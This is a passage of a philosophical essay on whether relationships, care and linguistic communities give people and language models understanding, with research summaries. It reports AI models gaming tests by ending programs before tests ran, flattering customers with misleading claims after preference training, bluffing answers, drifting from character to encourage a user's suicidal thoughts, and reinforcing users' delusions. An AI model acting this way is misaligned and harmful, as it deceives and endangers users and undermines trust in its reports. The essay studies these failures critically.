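Defenders can reply that sight also misleads people, yet they still learn about the world through it. We catch an illusion by moving closer, touching the object or asking someone else. A relationship can similarly improve a person's judgment if she remains free to check what she has come to believe. An outsider can often check it without sharing the new outlook. A listener who hears nothing special in a symphony can compare the student's answers with the score, and D's friends can say how she treats waiters.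 If a leader predicts the date the world will end, anyone can wait to see whether he is right. If he forbids his followers to talk to former members, he removes one of the ways they could discover that he is wrong.

This reply works well for perception and facts, but less well for values. Paul limits her paradox to cases with no neutral observer or agreed judge, and her main example is religious conversion. A sceptic may refuse even to try a believer's point of view, for fear of becoming someone he would now consider irrational. In *Unbound Odysseus*, Webb and Rosenbaum use psychoanalytic theories of development to explain why people both seek and fear such changes, and they suggest that this might dissolve the paradox. Their account might explain who is open to such a change, but it would not show whether the beliefs those people adopt are true.

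The reply also weakens the claim that understanding D requires the relationship. If M's new view is better because it fits D better, then someone who reached the same view another way, perhaps by reading D's letters, would understand D equally well. This leaves the developmental claim, that the relationship is a route to understanding. Only acquaintance with the experience itself still seems to require having been through the change.

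### Whether people become more accurate

Psychologists can test how often relationships make a person's understanding more accurate, and they have mostly studied how well people know each other. John Kurtz and Jennifer Sherker (2003) asked college roommates to rate their own and each other's personalities after two weeks of living together and again after fifteen. The ratings agreed more closely the second time. But roommates also tell each other how they see themselves, so the closer agreement may partly reflect a shared view of each person rather than greater accuracy.

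Longer relationships do not always bring better understanding. William Swann and Michael Gill (1997) found that people who had been together longer were more confident that they knew how their partners saw themselves, but not reliably more accurate. Geoff Thomas, Garth Fletcher and Craig Lange (1997) recorded married couples discussing a problem and asked each spouse to infer what the other had been thinking. Those who had been married longer were less accurate, possibly because people who think they know what their partner will say listen less carefully. The study compared different couples, so it does not show that any couple's accuracy declined over time.

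This evidence only weakly supports the philosophers' claim. Only the roommate study measured the same people's accuracy twice, and it covered a few months. None of the three studies followed people through parenthood, an apprenticeship or a conversion, or tested whether a relationship improved their judgment of anything beyond the partner. The studies do give a reason not to treat people's growing sense that they understand as a measure of how much they understand.

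### How a language model changes

Language models change too, in several ways that are easy to confuse:

| Kind of change | How long it lasts | What it shares with human transformation | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training that updates the weights | Until further training | Alters how the model responds in every later conversation | Usually, a relationship with a particular person |
| Text held in context | One conversation | Can lead to a new view of a particular person | A lasting effect |
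| Stored memory | Until someone deletes it | Builds up through repeated contact with one user | Any change in the model's weights |
| Drift of persona | Depends mostly on the latest message | An unplanned change of character in an emotional exchange | Persistence |

Training is the closest a language model comes to a lasting change of character. Developers can make a model more cautious or more friendly, and it will behave that way with new people. But they usually train it on text and judgments from many people, and they choose the goal, whereas Callard's student chose her own and could drop the course.

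Text in context can change a model's view much faster. If M described D to a model and then confessed her jealousy, the model could suggest "spontaneous" in place of "undignified" within seconds. In that respect it can revise a description as M did, and a user who knows D can check the suggestion.

Some products add memory by saving notes or passages from earlier conversations and inserting them into the context of later ones. The model is then like a woman with amnesia who reads her diary every morning. She can learn from it that she has a son and that he makes her laugh, and she may treat him better than a forgetful parent would. But the diary gives her testimony, and according to Paul's argument about the durian, testimony leaves out what the experience was like. A mistaken note also stays in use until somebody corrects it.

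### Persona drift

In some conversations a model's character seems to change. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured this in three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 characters, such as an editor, a jester and a ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each role. They averaged the model's activations for each role and for its ordinary answers as an assistant, then subtracted the average over the roles from the assistant average. The result is a direction called the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along it shows how close the model is to its usual character.

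Other models then played users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. All three tested models stayed close to their usual character when the subject was programming or writing, but moved well away from it when the simulated user worked through emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. This happened whichever of three other models played the user. In one conversation, Llama ended up encouraging a distressed user's thoughts of suicide.

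The change did not build up as it does in a friendship. From the latest user message alone, Lu and colleagues could predict 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. They conclude that a model's position depends more on what the user has just written than on where the model was before. These results suggest that a model would largely return to its old self when asked about a spreadsheet, whereas a widow who has grieved for a year would not. However, the latest message in a real conversation also depends on everything that came before it.

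A model's distance from its usual character is weak evidence of whether it has changed for the better. Lu and colleagues had Qwen play a role in one reply and then asked it a harmful question. Replies far from the assistant end were more often followed by harmful answers, with a moderate correlation (0.39 to 0.52 across the models). But the "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from that end, and the demon gave more harmful answers. The objection about cults applies here too, because measuring how much something has changed does not show whether it now judges more accurately.

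Lu and colleagues also found a way to limit the drift. At each step of the computation, they adjusted the activations *h* in several layers by the rule

*h* ← *h* − *v* × min(*h*·*v* − *τ*, 0)

where *v* is the Assistant Axis, *h*·*v* is the current position along it and *τ* is the lowest position allowed. Suppose *v* has length 1, the limit is 5 and the model is at 2. The minimum is then −3, so the rule adds three units of *v* and brings the model back to 5. A model already above 5 stays where it is. In Qwen and Llama, this reduced harmful answers to role-playing prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and emotional intelligence.

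The three models are smaller and older than the leading models of 2026, and the users were simulated, so the size of the drift may differ in newer models or with real people. Its direction is still a problem for the hope that a model could come to understand a person through long and intimate conversation. Murdoch thought that the main obstacle to seeing someone justly is fantasy, and *The Political Significance of Murdoch's Moral Thought* describes her ideal as seeing people undistorted by how one fears, expects or wishes them to be. A friend who knows a desperate person well can disagree with him about whether his life is worth living, whereas Llama, in the conversation about suicide, moved towards the user's view of himself.

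## Commitment to reality in people and in models

When a friend tells a desperate man that his life is worth living, she thinks he is mistaken, and she won't let the mistake pass just to keep him company. Some philosophers think language models lack this refusal to let mistakes pass. The idea goes back to John Haugeland, who wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that "computers don't give a damn".

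### Haugeland on knowing objects

Haugeland first argued from stories, and Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI* repeats one of them. Khoja sees the moon in a well and tries to hook it out. The hook catches on a rock, he pulls until it breaks loose, and he lands on his back. He then sees the moon in the sky and is proud of having put it back. To follow the story, a reader has to keep the whole situation in mind, including what Khoja gets wrong about it. Haugeland used other examples to make the deeper point that some understanding requires a sense of self, which experience can diminish or enlarge, and that computers have none. Current chatbots can explain Khoja's mistake, so the argument now depends on the point about a sense of self.

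His later argument, in *Having Thought* (1998), does not depend on what machines fail to do. In an interview with Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006), he says that asking how anything can be about anything means asking how someone can be right or wrong about a thing in a way that depends on the thing itself.

*Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* illustrates his answer with the example of an animal seen from a distance. A walker recognises it as a deer, but when she gets closer, she recognises it as a cow. These two recognitions do not conflict by themselves, because by "deer" she might mean "a deer, or a cow a long way off". They conflict only if deer do not turn into cows. Haugeland calls the ability to recognise and handle things a mundane skill. A constitutive skill is the ability to tell whether the results of mundane skills agree with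 the standards for that kind of thing. Given the standard that deer do not turn into cows, many close looks at a cow can "gang up on" one distant glimpse of a deer and show that it was wrong.

This works only if the walker keeps to the standard when it is inconvenient. If she concluded instead that the deer had become a cow, no observation could show that she had misidentified an animal. Haugeland therefore thinks that knowing objects requires a commitment to insisting that things meet the standards, with "a resolve not to stand for it if they don't". When things fail to meet them, people look for the mistake and fix it or, if every attempt fails, give up the standards.

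Agreement with other people cannot replace this commitment. Agreement settles what counts as a proper greeting in a community, but everyone in the community can still be wrong about deer, and an account of objective knowledge has to allow for that. Davidson's triangle faced the same difficulty with the father who calls foxes dogs.

In the interview, Haugeland distinguishes two kinds of responsibility. A scientist with the ordinary kind cares whether theory and observation agree, and works to resolve any conflict. The deeper kind is a willingness to face the possibility that the whole theory must be abandoned. In his view, astrologers show neither because they do not expose their claims to this risk.

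*Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* objects that Haugeland's standards can fail to work but can never be false. If all cats turned out to be robots, he would have to say that there had never been any cats, whereas most of us would say that there were cats and that we had been wrong about them. The objection seems right, but Haugeland's main point still holds. Someone who discovers that cats are robots still has to notice that this conflicts with her idea of a cat and refuse to accept the conflict, whether she then corrects the observation or the idea.

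### Smith's reckoning and judgment

Brian Cantwell Smith developed Haugeland's idea in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Keer (2022), in *Let’s try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again*, quotes his definitions. Reckoning is the manipulation of representations by a system that does not itself understand what they are about or hold them to account. People can interpret its results as being about the world, as they do with a calculator's. Judgment belongs to a system that takes objects to be objects and lets the world overrule its representations. In his article for Scientific American, *What’s Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, Smith sets out what judgment requires:

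- The system is oriented towards the world itself, not only towards the representations it receives.
- It can distinguish appearance from reality, and it defers to reality when they differ.
- It has something at stake, because real events can threaten it.
- It cares about what it is thinking about and will defend the truth.
- It is committed to the world as a single whole, in which everything has to fit together.
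- It holds its own concepts to account and replaces them if they do not do justice to the world.

Smith illustrates the commitment to a single world with a cup of coffee. If the cup seemed to leap two inches into the air, he would not believe it. He would suspect that he had blinked or that someone had jostled the desk, because impossible things do not happen.

In another of Smith's examples, a user tells a computer to copy a file to the USB stick in a slot, and a trickster swaps the stick just before the copying starts. The computer copies the file to the wrong stick. Smith says that it cannot distinguish the particular stick from whatever is in the slot. A person could also miss the swap, but if someone told her about it, she would say that her file was on the wrong stick. A language model given the same information would say so too, so drawing the distinction is not enough to separate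 people from models. Smith's argument also needs the difference to matter to the system. In Mitchell's *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, a tribute written after his death, Smith is explicit that a system must care about the difference between right and wrong as well as detect it.

The demand for stakes resembles the enactivists' argument from the precariousness of life and is open to the same objections. Deference to reality faces a different problem. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence; Cloud Ethics (Dual Review)*, Hauser points out that algorithms now create some social facts, such as credit scores. A bank clerk who defers to a customer's credit score is therefore deferring to an algorithm's output.

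### Three things "caring" can mean

Three bookkeepers might each care about getting the accounts right in a different sense. The first has a feeling of caring. She feels sick at the thought of an error but is too anxious to look for one. The second is disposed to correct errors. The work bores her, but she rechecks every total that looks odd and corrects any errors, even when this makes extra work. The third accepts responsibility for the accounts by signing them, and she will lose her licence if they are false.

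Whether a model has the feeling is a question about consciousness. A column in Communications of the ACM argues that care is more than affection, that people show it by taking stands and keeping commitments to one another, and that models do neither. It adds that when a model causes damage, we hold its designers responsible. This is true, but responsibility depends partly on institutions, and the law could change who is liable without changing how a model deals with evidence.

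The disposition to correct errors is the easiest of the three to test and the most closely connected to answerability. The child on the frozen pond treated her belief as wrong by giving it up when the ice cracked, whatever she felt and whoever was to blame. *Haugeland's understanding* (2025) argues against treating care as an addition to an existing understanding. On its reading, care and the capacity for responsibility make understanding possible. But if they change everything else about a thinker, they ought to change what she does when her claims conflict with the facts, and researchers can look for that difference in people and in models.

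### Indifference to truth after preference training

In a 1986 essay, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished lying from what he called bullshit. A liar keeps track of the truth to hide it, while a bullshitter does not care whether what he says is true. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured this indifference in language models. They asked a model a multiple-choice question about a statement and took the probability it gave to "true" as its belief, *p*. They then recorded whether the model told a user that the statement was true (*y* = 1) or false (*y* = 0).

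Bullshit Index = 1 − |*r*(*p*, *y*)|

Here *r* is the correlation between belief and claim. The index is 0 if claims follow beliefs perfectly. It is also 0 if claims are always the opposite of beliefs, because a consistent liar is not indifferent to the truth. An index of 1 means claims and beliefs are unrelated.

A hypothetical salesman is 90% sure that each of 50 phones has a certain feature, and only 10% sure that each of another 50 has it. He tells customers that the first 50 have the feature, and says the same about 30 of the others. The correlation between his beliefs and his claims is 0.5, and his index is also 0.5.

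Liang and colleagues tested shopping assistants in much the same position. A customer asked about a feature, and the assistant had information that the cheapest product had it, information that the product lacked it, or no information about whether it did. The study compared a small model, Llama-3-8b, before and after training that rewarded the customer's immediate satisfaction. The table shows how often the model claimed that the product had the feature.

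| What the model's information showed | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5 | 97.8 |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9 | 84.5 |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8 | 67.9 |

The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285. The model's multiple-choice answers did not get worse to the same extent, so Liang and colleagues conclude that the training made it uncommitted to reporting the truth rather than confused about it. Customers were happier, and they gave more than 80% of replies the top rating. But misleading statements that were literally true harmed customers' choices nearly twice as much as before.

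A salesman on commission might change in the same way for a similar reason, since the training rewarded pleasing the customer before anyone found out what the product could do. The experiment shows that the model had a fair tendency to report what its information supports, and that a few thousand ratings can remove much of it. The two kinds of output that the index compares agreed much better before the training than after it, and this holds even if, as a critic may point out, the "belief" is itself only an answer to another question.

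The size of the effect depends on the setting. In 2,400 broader scenarios, preference training increased four kinds of bullshit, including vague wording and unsupported claims, by only about 8 to 10%. Human raters also agreed poorly about which replies counted as bullshit. Preference training does not always work against the truth, because raters can reward accuracy when they recognise it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which it made models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

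### Telling a belief from a fact

Language models make some errors by focusing too much on whether a statement is true. Suzgun and colleagues (2025) gave 24 models 13,000 questions about facts and beliefs. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) reports that the newer models correctly judged true and false statements about 91% of the time. However, these models were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's stated belief when it was false than when it was true, and tended to correct the user instead. The reduction was only 1.6% for a third person's beliefs, as in statements beginning "Mary believes that".

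This looks like a failure to distinguish how things seem to someone from how they are, which is one of Smith's conditions. But the good results for Mary suggest that the models could make the distinction. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, tested this explanation on ten open-weight models, with prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes. They varied the verb and, in some prompts, added an instruction about checking the facts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when X was false:

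| How the user put it | No instruction | Told to check facts | Told not to check facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I believe", "think", "suppose" or "am certain" | 48.3 | 37.2 | 80.7 |
| "I vaguely remember" | 33.4 | 25.0 | 62.0 |
| "I am 80% confident" | 57.0 | 36.0 | 81.5 |
| "I seriously doubt" | 69.1 | 61.2 | 80.6 |

One sentence of instruction corrected many of the errors, so the models were mostly answering the wrong question, namely whether X was true. The results for "I seriously doubt" support this reading. Without the instruction, the models did worse on this phrase when X was true (54.4%), as expected if they were checking facts, because doubting a true statement is a mistake. The models' written reasoning also fits, since they were right about false beliefs 25.1% of the time when it included a fact check and 75.8% of the time when it did not.

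Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading commercial models, and Suzgun's "newer" models date from 2024 onwards, so the exact rates may be out of date. But these models erred by insisting on the facts when the user had only asked what he believed, which counts against the idea that models are simply indifferent to truth. The shopping assistant made the opposite error, ignoring the facts to please a customer. A person with good judgment can tell when the truth of a claim is what matters, but neither the assistant nor these models could do so reliably.

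### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues asked a language model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They explain such answers in two stages, the first of which is statistical. Nothing about a person predicts their birthday, so a model trained to imitate text about birthdays will produce plausible dates for people who rarely appear in its training text. They show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model trained only to predict text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

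Later training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know. But developers compare models using tests that give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. On such a test, a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns none. Of the ten influential tests that *Why Language Models Hallucinate* examines, only one gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gives very little.

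The remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence threshold *t* and charging *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. A model whose answer is right with probability *p* then expects

score = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, an error costs three points, and a guess with a 30% chance of being right loses 1.8 points on average. A model trained this way should answer only when it is at least 75% sure.

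To follow such a rule, a model needs to be calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance of rain. Training a model to predict text encourages calibration, because the logarithmic loss penalises overconfidence heavily. Suppose one word comes next in 70% of similar passages and another in the remaining 30%. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61, which rises to 0.76 if it gives them 0.9 and 0.1.

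Later training can undo a model's calibration, the match between its confidence and its accuracy. In OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, the average gap between the two on multiple-choice questions was 0.7 percentage points after training on text and 7.4 points after further training on human preferences. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) suggests that one reason is that people rating answers often prefer confident ones. It also reports that models systematically overestimate how likely they are to be right.

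A table of past rainfall can be well calibrated without caring about anything, so calibration alone does not show commitment to reality. But without some estimate of where it is likely to be wrong, a system cannot direct a search for its errors. Kalai and colleagues also point out that the models' bluffing resembles that of students. When a student guesses because an exam rewards it, we do not usually conclude that she cannot tell knowing from guessing.

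### Answers that a program can check

Training on checkable answers takes the customer's pleasure out of the reward. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, and in one common method the adjustment for each solution depends on

advantage = reward − average reward for that problem

Persuasive wording does not affect whether a proof checker accepts a solution. If two of eight solutions pass, the average reward is 0.25, so each successful solution has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has one of −0.25.

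In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that a model trained mainly this way had raised its score on a difficult mathematics contest from 15.6% to 71.0%. During training, the model began to stop partway through a solution, go back over earlier steps and try another approach, though nobody had given it examples of this. This behaviour is hard to describe without saying that the model looks for mistakes and corrects them, as the bored bookkeeper does.

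A defender of Smith can accept all this and still deny that the model has judgment. The trainers chose the problems and wrote the checking program, and the training favours whatever passes the check. If the check has a gap, the model learns to exploit it. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a model that, while being trained on programming tasks, had learned to make tests pass without writing working code, for instance by ending the program before the tests could run. The trainers wanted a working program, but the model's standard was passing the tests. A programmer who cared about the software would have treated such a pass as worthless.

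People also learn their standards from others, and students also cheat. Smith needs something like Haugeland's deeper responsibility, the ability to reject the standard itself. A good engineer sometimes tells her manager that the tests measure the wrong thing. A model can write the same thing and may be right, but if its training repeatedly rewarded passing bad tests, it would probably stop objecting. Many engineers might stop too, although some resign instead. Haugeland thought that people can refuse the rules they have been given but that a computer cannot refuse its highest-priority program. Training differs somewhat from such a program because developers do not write down what the model will do. Still, a model cannot leave its training, and nobody has shown that one would keep a standard its training consistently punished.

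### Testing people

Defenders of the contrast usually compare models with people at their best. Psychologists have measured how people behave more generally and found them less committed to reality than that comparison suggests.

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues in Sweden showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which they found more attractive. In some trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of these switches. Many gave reasons that could only apply to the rejected face. One man said he had chosen a woman because he liked earrings, though the woman he had actually chosen wore none.

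In 2012, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg used a similar trick on moral opinions, which may be easier to remember than a preference between two strangers. They reversed two of the statements that each participant had just rated, so that people who had agreed with a principle seemed to have rejected it. Of 160 participants, 69% missed at least one of the two changes, and many argued fluently for the opposite of their own view. Like the model that began an explanation with "Most I've seen", they gave plausible reasons that cannot have been the real ones.

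Brain injury can produce the same behaviour in an extreme form. The neurologist Armin Schnider described a 58-year-old woman who insisted that she had to leave the hospital to feed her baby, although her "baby" was over thirty. She believed this and acted on it, and caring a great deal about her baby did not correct her. Schnider thinks that the front of the brain normally checks, within a fraction of a second, whether a memory concerns the present, and that patients like her have lost this filter. If he is right, part of a person's commitment to reality depends on a particular mechanism that can break while speech, intelligence and feeling remain largely intact.

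Healthy people also check some claims more carefully than others. In a 1992 experiment by Peter Ditto and David Lopez, students dipped a strip of paper in their saliva to test for an enzyme deficiency that the experimenters had invented. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Students who thought this meant they were ill waited longer before accepting the result and were more likely to repeat the test than students who thought it meant they were healthy. Double-checking bad news can be sensible, but someone who wants the truth also has a reason to double-check good news, because a false assurance of health can be dangerous.

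What people claim also depends on what they gain by it. In 2015, John Bullock and colleagues asked Americans factual questions about politics, such as whether unemployment had risen under a particular president. Democrats and Republicans gave different answers, each favouring their own side. Small payments for correct answers, and for admitting ignorance, sharply reduced the difference. Some participants had evidently given answers that supported their party instead of reporting what they believed. This gap between belief and claim is close to what the Bullshit Index measures, and paying people to say "I don't know" is close to the remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose for models.

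People's calibration varies in the same way. American weather forecasters are very well calibrated about rain, and they find out every day whether they were right. Doctors in a 1981 study were far less well calibrated. When they were most confident that a patient had pneumonia, an X-ray confirmed it only about one time in five. The doctors probably cared about their patients at least as much as the forecasters cared about rain, so feedback seems a more likely explanation for the difference than commitment.

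### When a chatbot and a user share a delusion

Since 2025, journalists and psychiatrists have reported conversations in which a user and a chatbot reinforce false beliefs until the user loses touch with reality. In August 2025, Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman described one case in the New York Times. Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter with no history of mental illness, spent about 300 hours over three weeks discussing mathematics with ChatGPT and came to believe that he had made a revolutionary discovery. He asked the chatbot more than fifty times whether the discovery was real, and its answers kept reassuring him. He gave up the belief after he described the theory to another company's chatbot, Gemini, and got the answer that it was almost certainly false.

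Brooks did try to check his belief, but he used a chatbot whose answers supported it whether or not it was true. Suppose he had started with odds of 1 to 1,000 that the discovery was real, and treated each reassurance as an independent report, six times as likely if the discovery was real as if it was not. Five reassurances would raise the odds to 7,776 to 1,000, a probability of 0.89. But because the chatbot would have produced the same reassurances either way, they were not evidence, and the odds should have stayed at 1 to 1,000.

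Kartik Chandra and colleagues (2026) modeled a more careful user mathematically. Their simulated user updates his beliefs perfectly by Bayes' theorem, and the chatbot tends to choose replies that support whatever he has just said. Some of these users still became confident of false beliefs, even when they knew that the chatbot might be flattering them. This also happened when the chatbot could report only true facts, because a selection of true facts can mislead, as it did the shopping assistant's customers.

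Clinical reports add detail, but the chatbot's role is hard to isolate. Joseph Pierre and colleagues described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that a chatbot was putting her in touch with her dead brother. The chatbot told her that she was not crazy. She had also gone without sleep and was taking stimulants for an attention disorder, and either could have contributed. In 2026, Jared Moore and colleagues analysed more than 390,000 messages from the conversations of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the users' messages, and the chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. Moore and colleagues selected these users because they reported harm, so the figures describe conversations that had gone wrong.

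None of these cases shows how common the problem is. The available estimates measure different things:

- OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 people.
- Anthropic reported in January 2026 that about one in 1,300 of the Claude conversations it sampled had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality.
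- Danish researchers who searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients found 38 whose notes suggested harm from chatbots, most often through delusions.

OpenAI's figure includes people who would have been ill anyway, and several people in a thousand have a psychotic disorder at any time. Anthropic's figure counts conversations with a potential for harm, not people who came to believe something false. Both companies classified their own customers' conversations automatically. The Danish search would have missed patients whose doctors never asked about chatbots. So there is good evidence that chatbots sometimes reinforce delusions, but no reliable estimate of how many delusions they cause or how many would have been milder without them.

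### A standard that people sometimes meet

Commitment to reality looks more like a standard that people meet on some occasions, often with help from instruments, colleagues and rivals, than a trait they simply have. Much depends on circumstances. The same people give more accurate answers when they are rewarded for accuracy, forecasters become calibrated when they can check their forecasts against the weather every day, and Brooks recovered when he asked a source that did not merely repeat his hopes. This is consistent with Smith's view of judgment as the standard to which human thinking should aspire, since an ideal can be good even if people often fall short of it.

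A defender can fairly reply that people have the capacity even when they fail to use it. The man who praised the earrings could have compared the photographs, and he would probably have been embarrassed to learn about the switch. But a model that wrongly tells a user he does not hold a belief also has the capacity to answer correctly, since it does so when one sentence is added to the prompt. If occasional success is enough to credit people with a disposition to correct their errors, models should not be denied it because they occasionally fail. The better case for a difference is that some people keep to a standard of truth when they are rewarded for dropping it. They have given up a theory, a job or a faith because they became convinced that it rested on something false, even though everyone around them rewarded them for keeping it. Most people never do this, and there is no comparable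 evidence that any model has held on to a standard against its own training.

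## Whether models inherit grounding from the people who wrote their text

A language model might write sentences that are true or false of real things even though it has no body, relationships or commitment to truth. People talk about Napoleon without having met him. According to externalists about reference, what a word names depends on the word's history and on other speakers, not just on the experience or beliefs of the person using it. If they are right, a model's words could get their connection to the world from the people who wrote its training text. This is probably the best reply to the claim that models have only coherence.

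### Names, elms and beeches

In lectures in 1970, Saul Kripke argued against the idea that a name refers to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs. Many people know only one thing about the logician Kurt Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagined that an unknown man called Schmidt had found the proof and Gödel had taken the credit. It seems obvious that these people would still be talking about Gödel when they used his name, and would be wrong about him. But if a name referred to whoever fit the speaker's beliefs, they would be talking about Schmidt.

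On Kripke's account, someone gives a person a name, and others learn it and pass it on to people who will never meet that person. A speaker today refers to Gödel because her use of the name belongs to a chain of uses that leads back to him. Kripke also requires each person who learns the name to intend to use it for the same person the previous speaker did, a condition that matters for language models. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has started a new chain.

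Hilary Putnam made a similar point about general terms in 1975. Many people cannot tell an elm from a beech, and know only that both are trees. Yet if such a person points at an elm and calls it a beech, he says something false, so his word "beech" must refer to beeches. He can use the word because he relies on other people who can tell the trees apart. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour. He also imagined a planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have had the same beliefs about what they called "water". Putnam held that they would still have been referring to different liquids, because each group had learned the word around a different one.

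Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply these ideas to models. They imagine ants at a picnic whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a logic student, Luke, who texts the same sentence. Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and it was false. His message is still a false statement about Peano, while the ants have said nothing. Luke knows almost nothing about Peano, so his knowledge cannot explain the difference, but he got the name from people whose use of it leads back to Peano. A model trained on the sentence Luke read gets the name from the same people. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this history may be enough for the model's word to refer to Peano too.

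They don't claim to have proved that a model's words refer, because they leave open whether the model belongs to the community whose use of the name "Peano" traces back to him. They also ask only whether the words refer, not whether the model itself does. A photocopy of Luke's message contains a word that refers to Peano, but the photocopier isn't referring to him.

### Whether a speaker has to intend anything

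The extension to models is most likely to fail at Kripke's condition about intention. Mandelkern and Linzen reject a strong version of the condition, that a speaker must intend a word to refer to whatever fits her beliefs, because Luke would then be referring to Gödel. They also reject a requirement that she think about her linguistic community, because small children never do. That leaves an implicit intention to use a word as others use it. They do not decide whether models have this intention, but they warn against demanding more of models than of children.

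Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that models lack the intentions their outputs would need to have meaning. Their argument does not depend on whether a model has had contact with what it writes about. Suppose Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window". The history of English gives "bat" two meanings but does not settle which one she used. If she thinks the thing is an animal, but everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, they will naturally take her to mean the equipment. Yet most people would judge that what she said is false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that her intention helps to settle the meaning, even against the most natural interpretation.

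They find the same dependence in pronouns and in words such as "tall", since a five-year-old boy can be tall for his age but not compared with people in general. They then extend the argument to all words, because the same sounds can belong to different conventions. "Boot" can mean part of a car in Britain but means footwear in Canada. Since models have no intentions to determine which meaning applies, their outputs are strictly meaningless, although readers can still learn true things from them.

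The examples show that a word's history does not always settle which meaning it has. But a model's internal processing often settles it, as when "baseball" earlier in a text removes the animal features from the vector for "bat". If a model wrote Sita's sentence, researchers could check whether features for animals or for sports equipment were active when it produced the word, and whether changing them altered what it wrote next. Asking the model afterwards would give weaker evidence, since it might settle on a meaning only when asked. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that an active feature is not an intention, because intending requires an agent who wants to be understood. That may be true, but their argument would then depend on a theory of intention, because ambiguity alone would not show that the output lacks a definite meaning.

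Mandelkern and Linzen end with a thought experiment about Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen of text that responds to his brainwaves. He learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" and the sentence about Peano. They expect most people to accept that Izzy refers to Peano, and they think externalism removes the puzzle about models in the same way. But Izzy is a living person who wants to get out, and this may be why we count him as a speaker. The example is good evidence that isolation does not prevent reference, though it is not good evidence that a system without wants can belong to a linguistic community.

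Words that a model makes up are a further difficulty. Suppose a model finds a new fault in a program, names it "Brimlet" and keeps using the name correctly. No human history connects that name with that fault. In 2024, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald defended the view that even new sentences can inherit their meaning from human text, but argued that new names for new things are hard to explain by inheritance. Such names would be easier to explain if models had beliefs and intentions, perhaps of a very simple kind.

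### How training could give a model's states a function

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask about the vectors inside a language model as well as the words it produces. Their vector grounding problem, a successor to Harnad's symbol grounding problem, is whether these lists of numbers represent anything outside language, regardless of how human readers interpret the output. A thought experiment that Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published in 2020 gives a reason to doubt that they do. Two castaways on neighbouring islands exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A brilliant octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the signals, then cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. The octopus has no experience of life on the islands, so its messages about coconuts seem to mean only what the castaways read into them.

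Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five notions of grounding and think only reference can solve the grounding problem, because the other four just connect one representation to another. To show that richer data would not help by itself, they imagine an implant that records everything a person perceives and does from birth. A network that learned to predict millions of these recordings would link words closely to sights, sounds and movements, and the recordings would contain far more information about the world than text does. But the network would still be learning from a record of other people's contact with the world.

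They also deny that a model's vectors are about something just because they share its structure. In a 2022 study that they describe, researchers showed GPT-3 the numerical codes for some colours, and it gave good codes for other colour words. This suggests that its vectors for colour words are related to one another much as the colours are. But similar structures are easy to find, as Newman's objection to Russell showed, so something else has to determine what the vectors are about.

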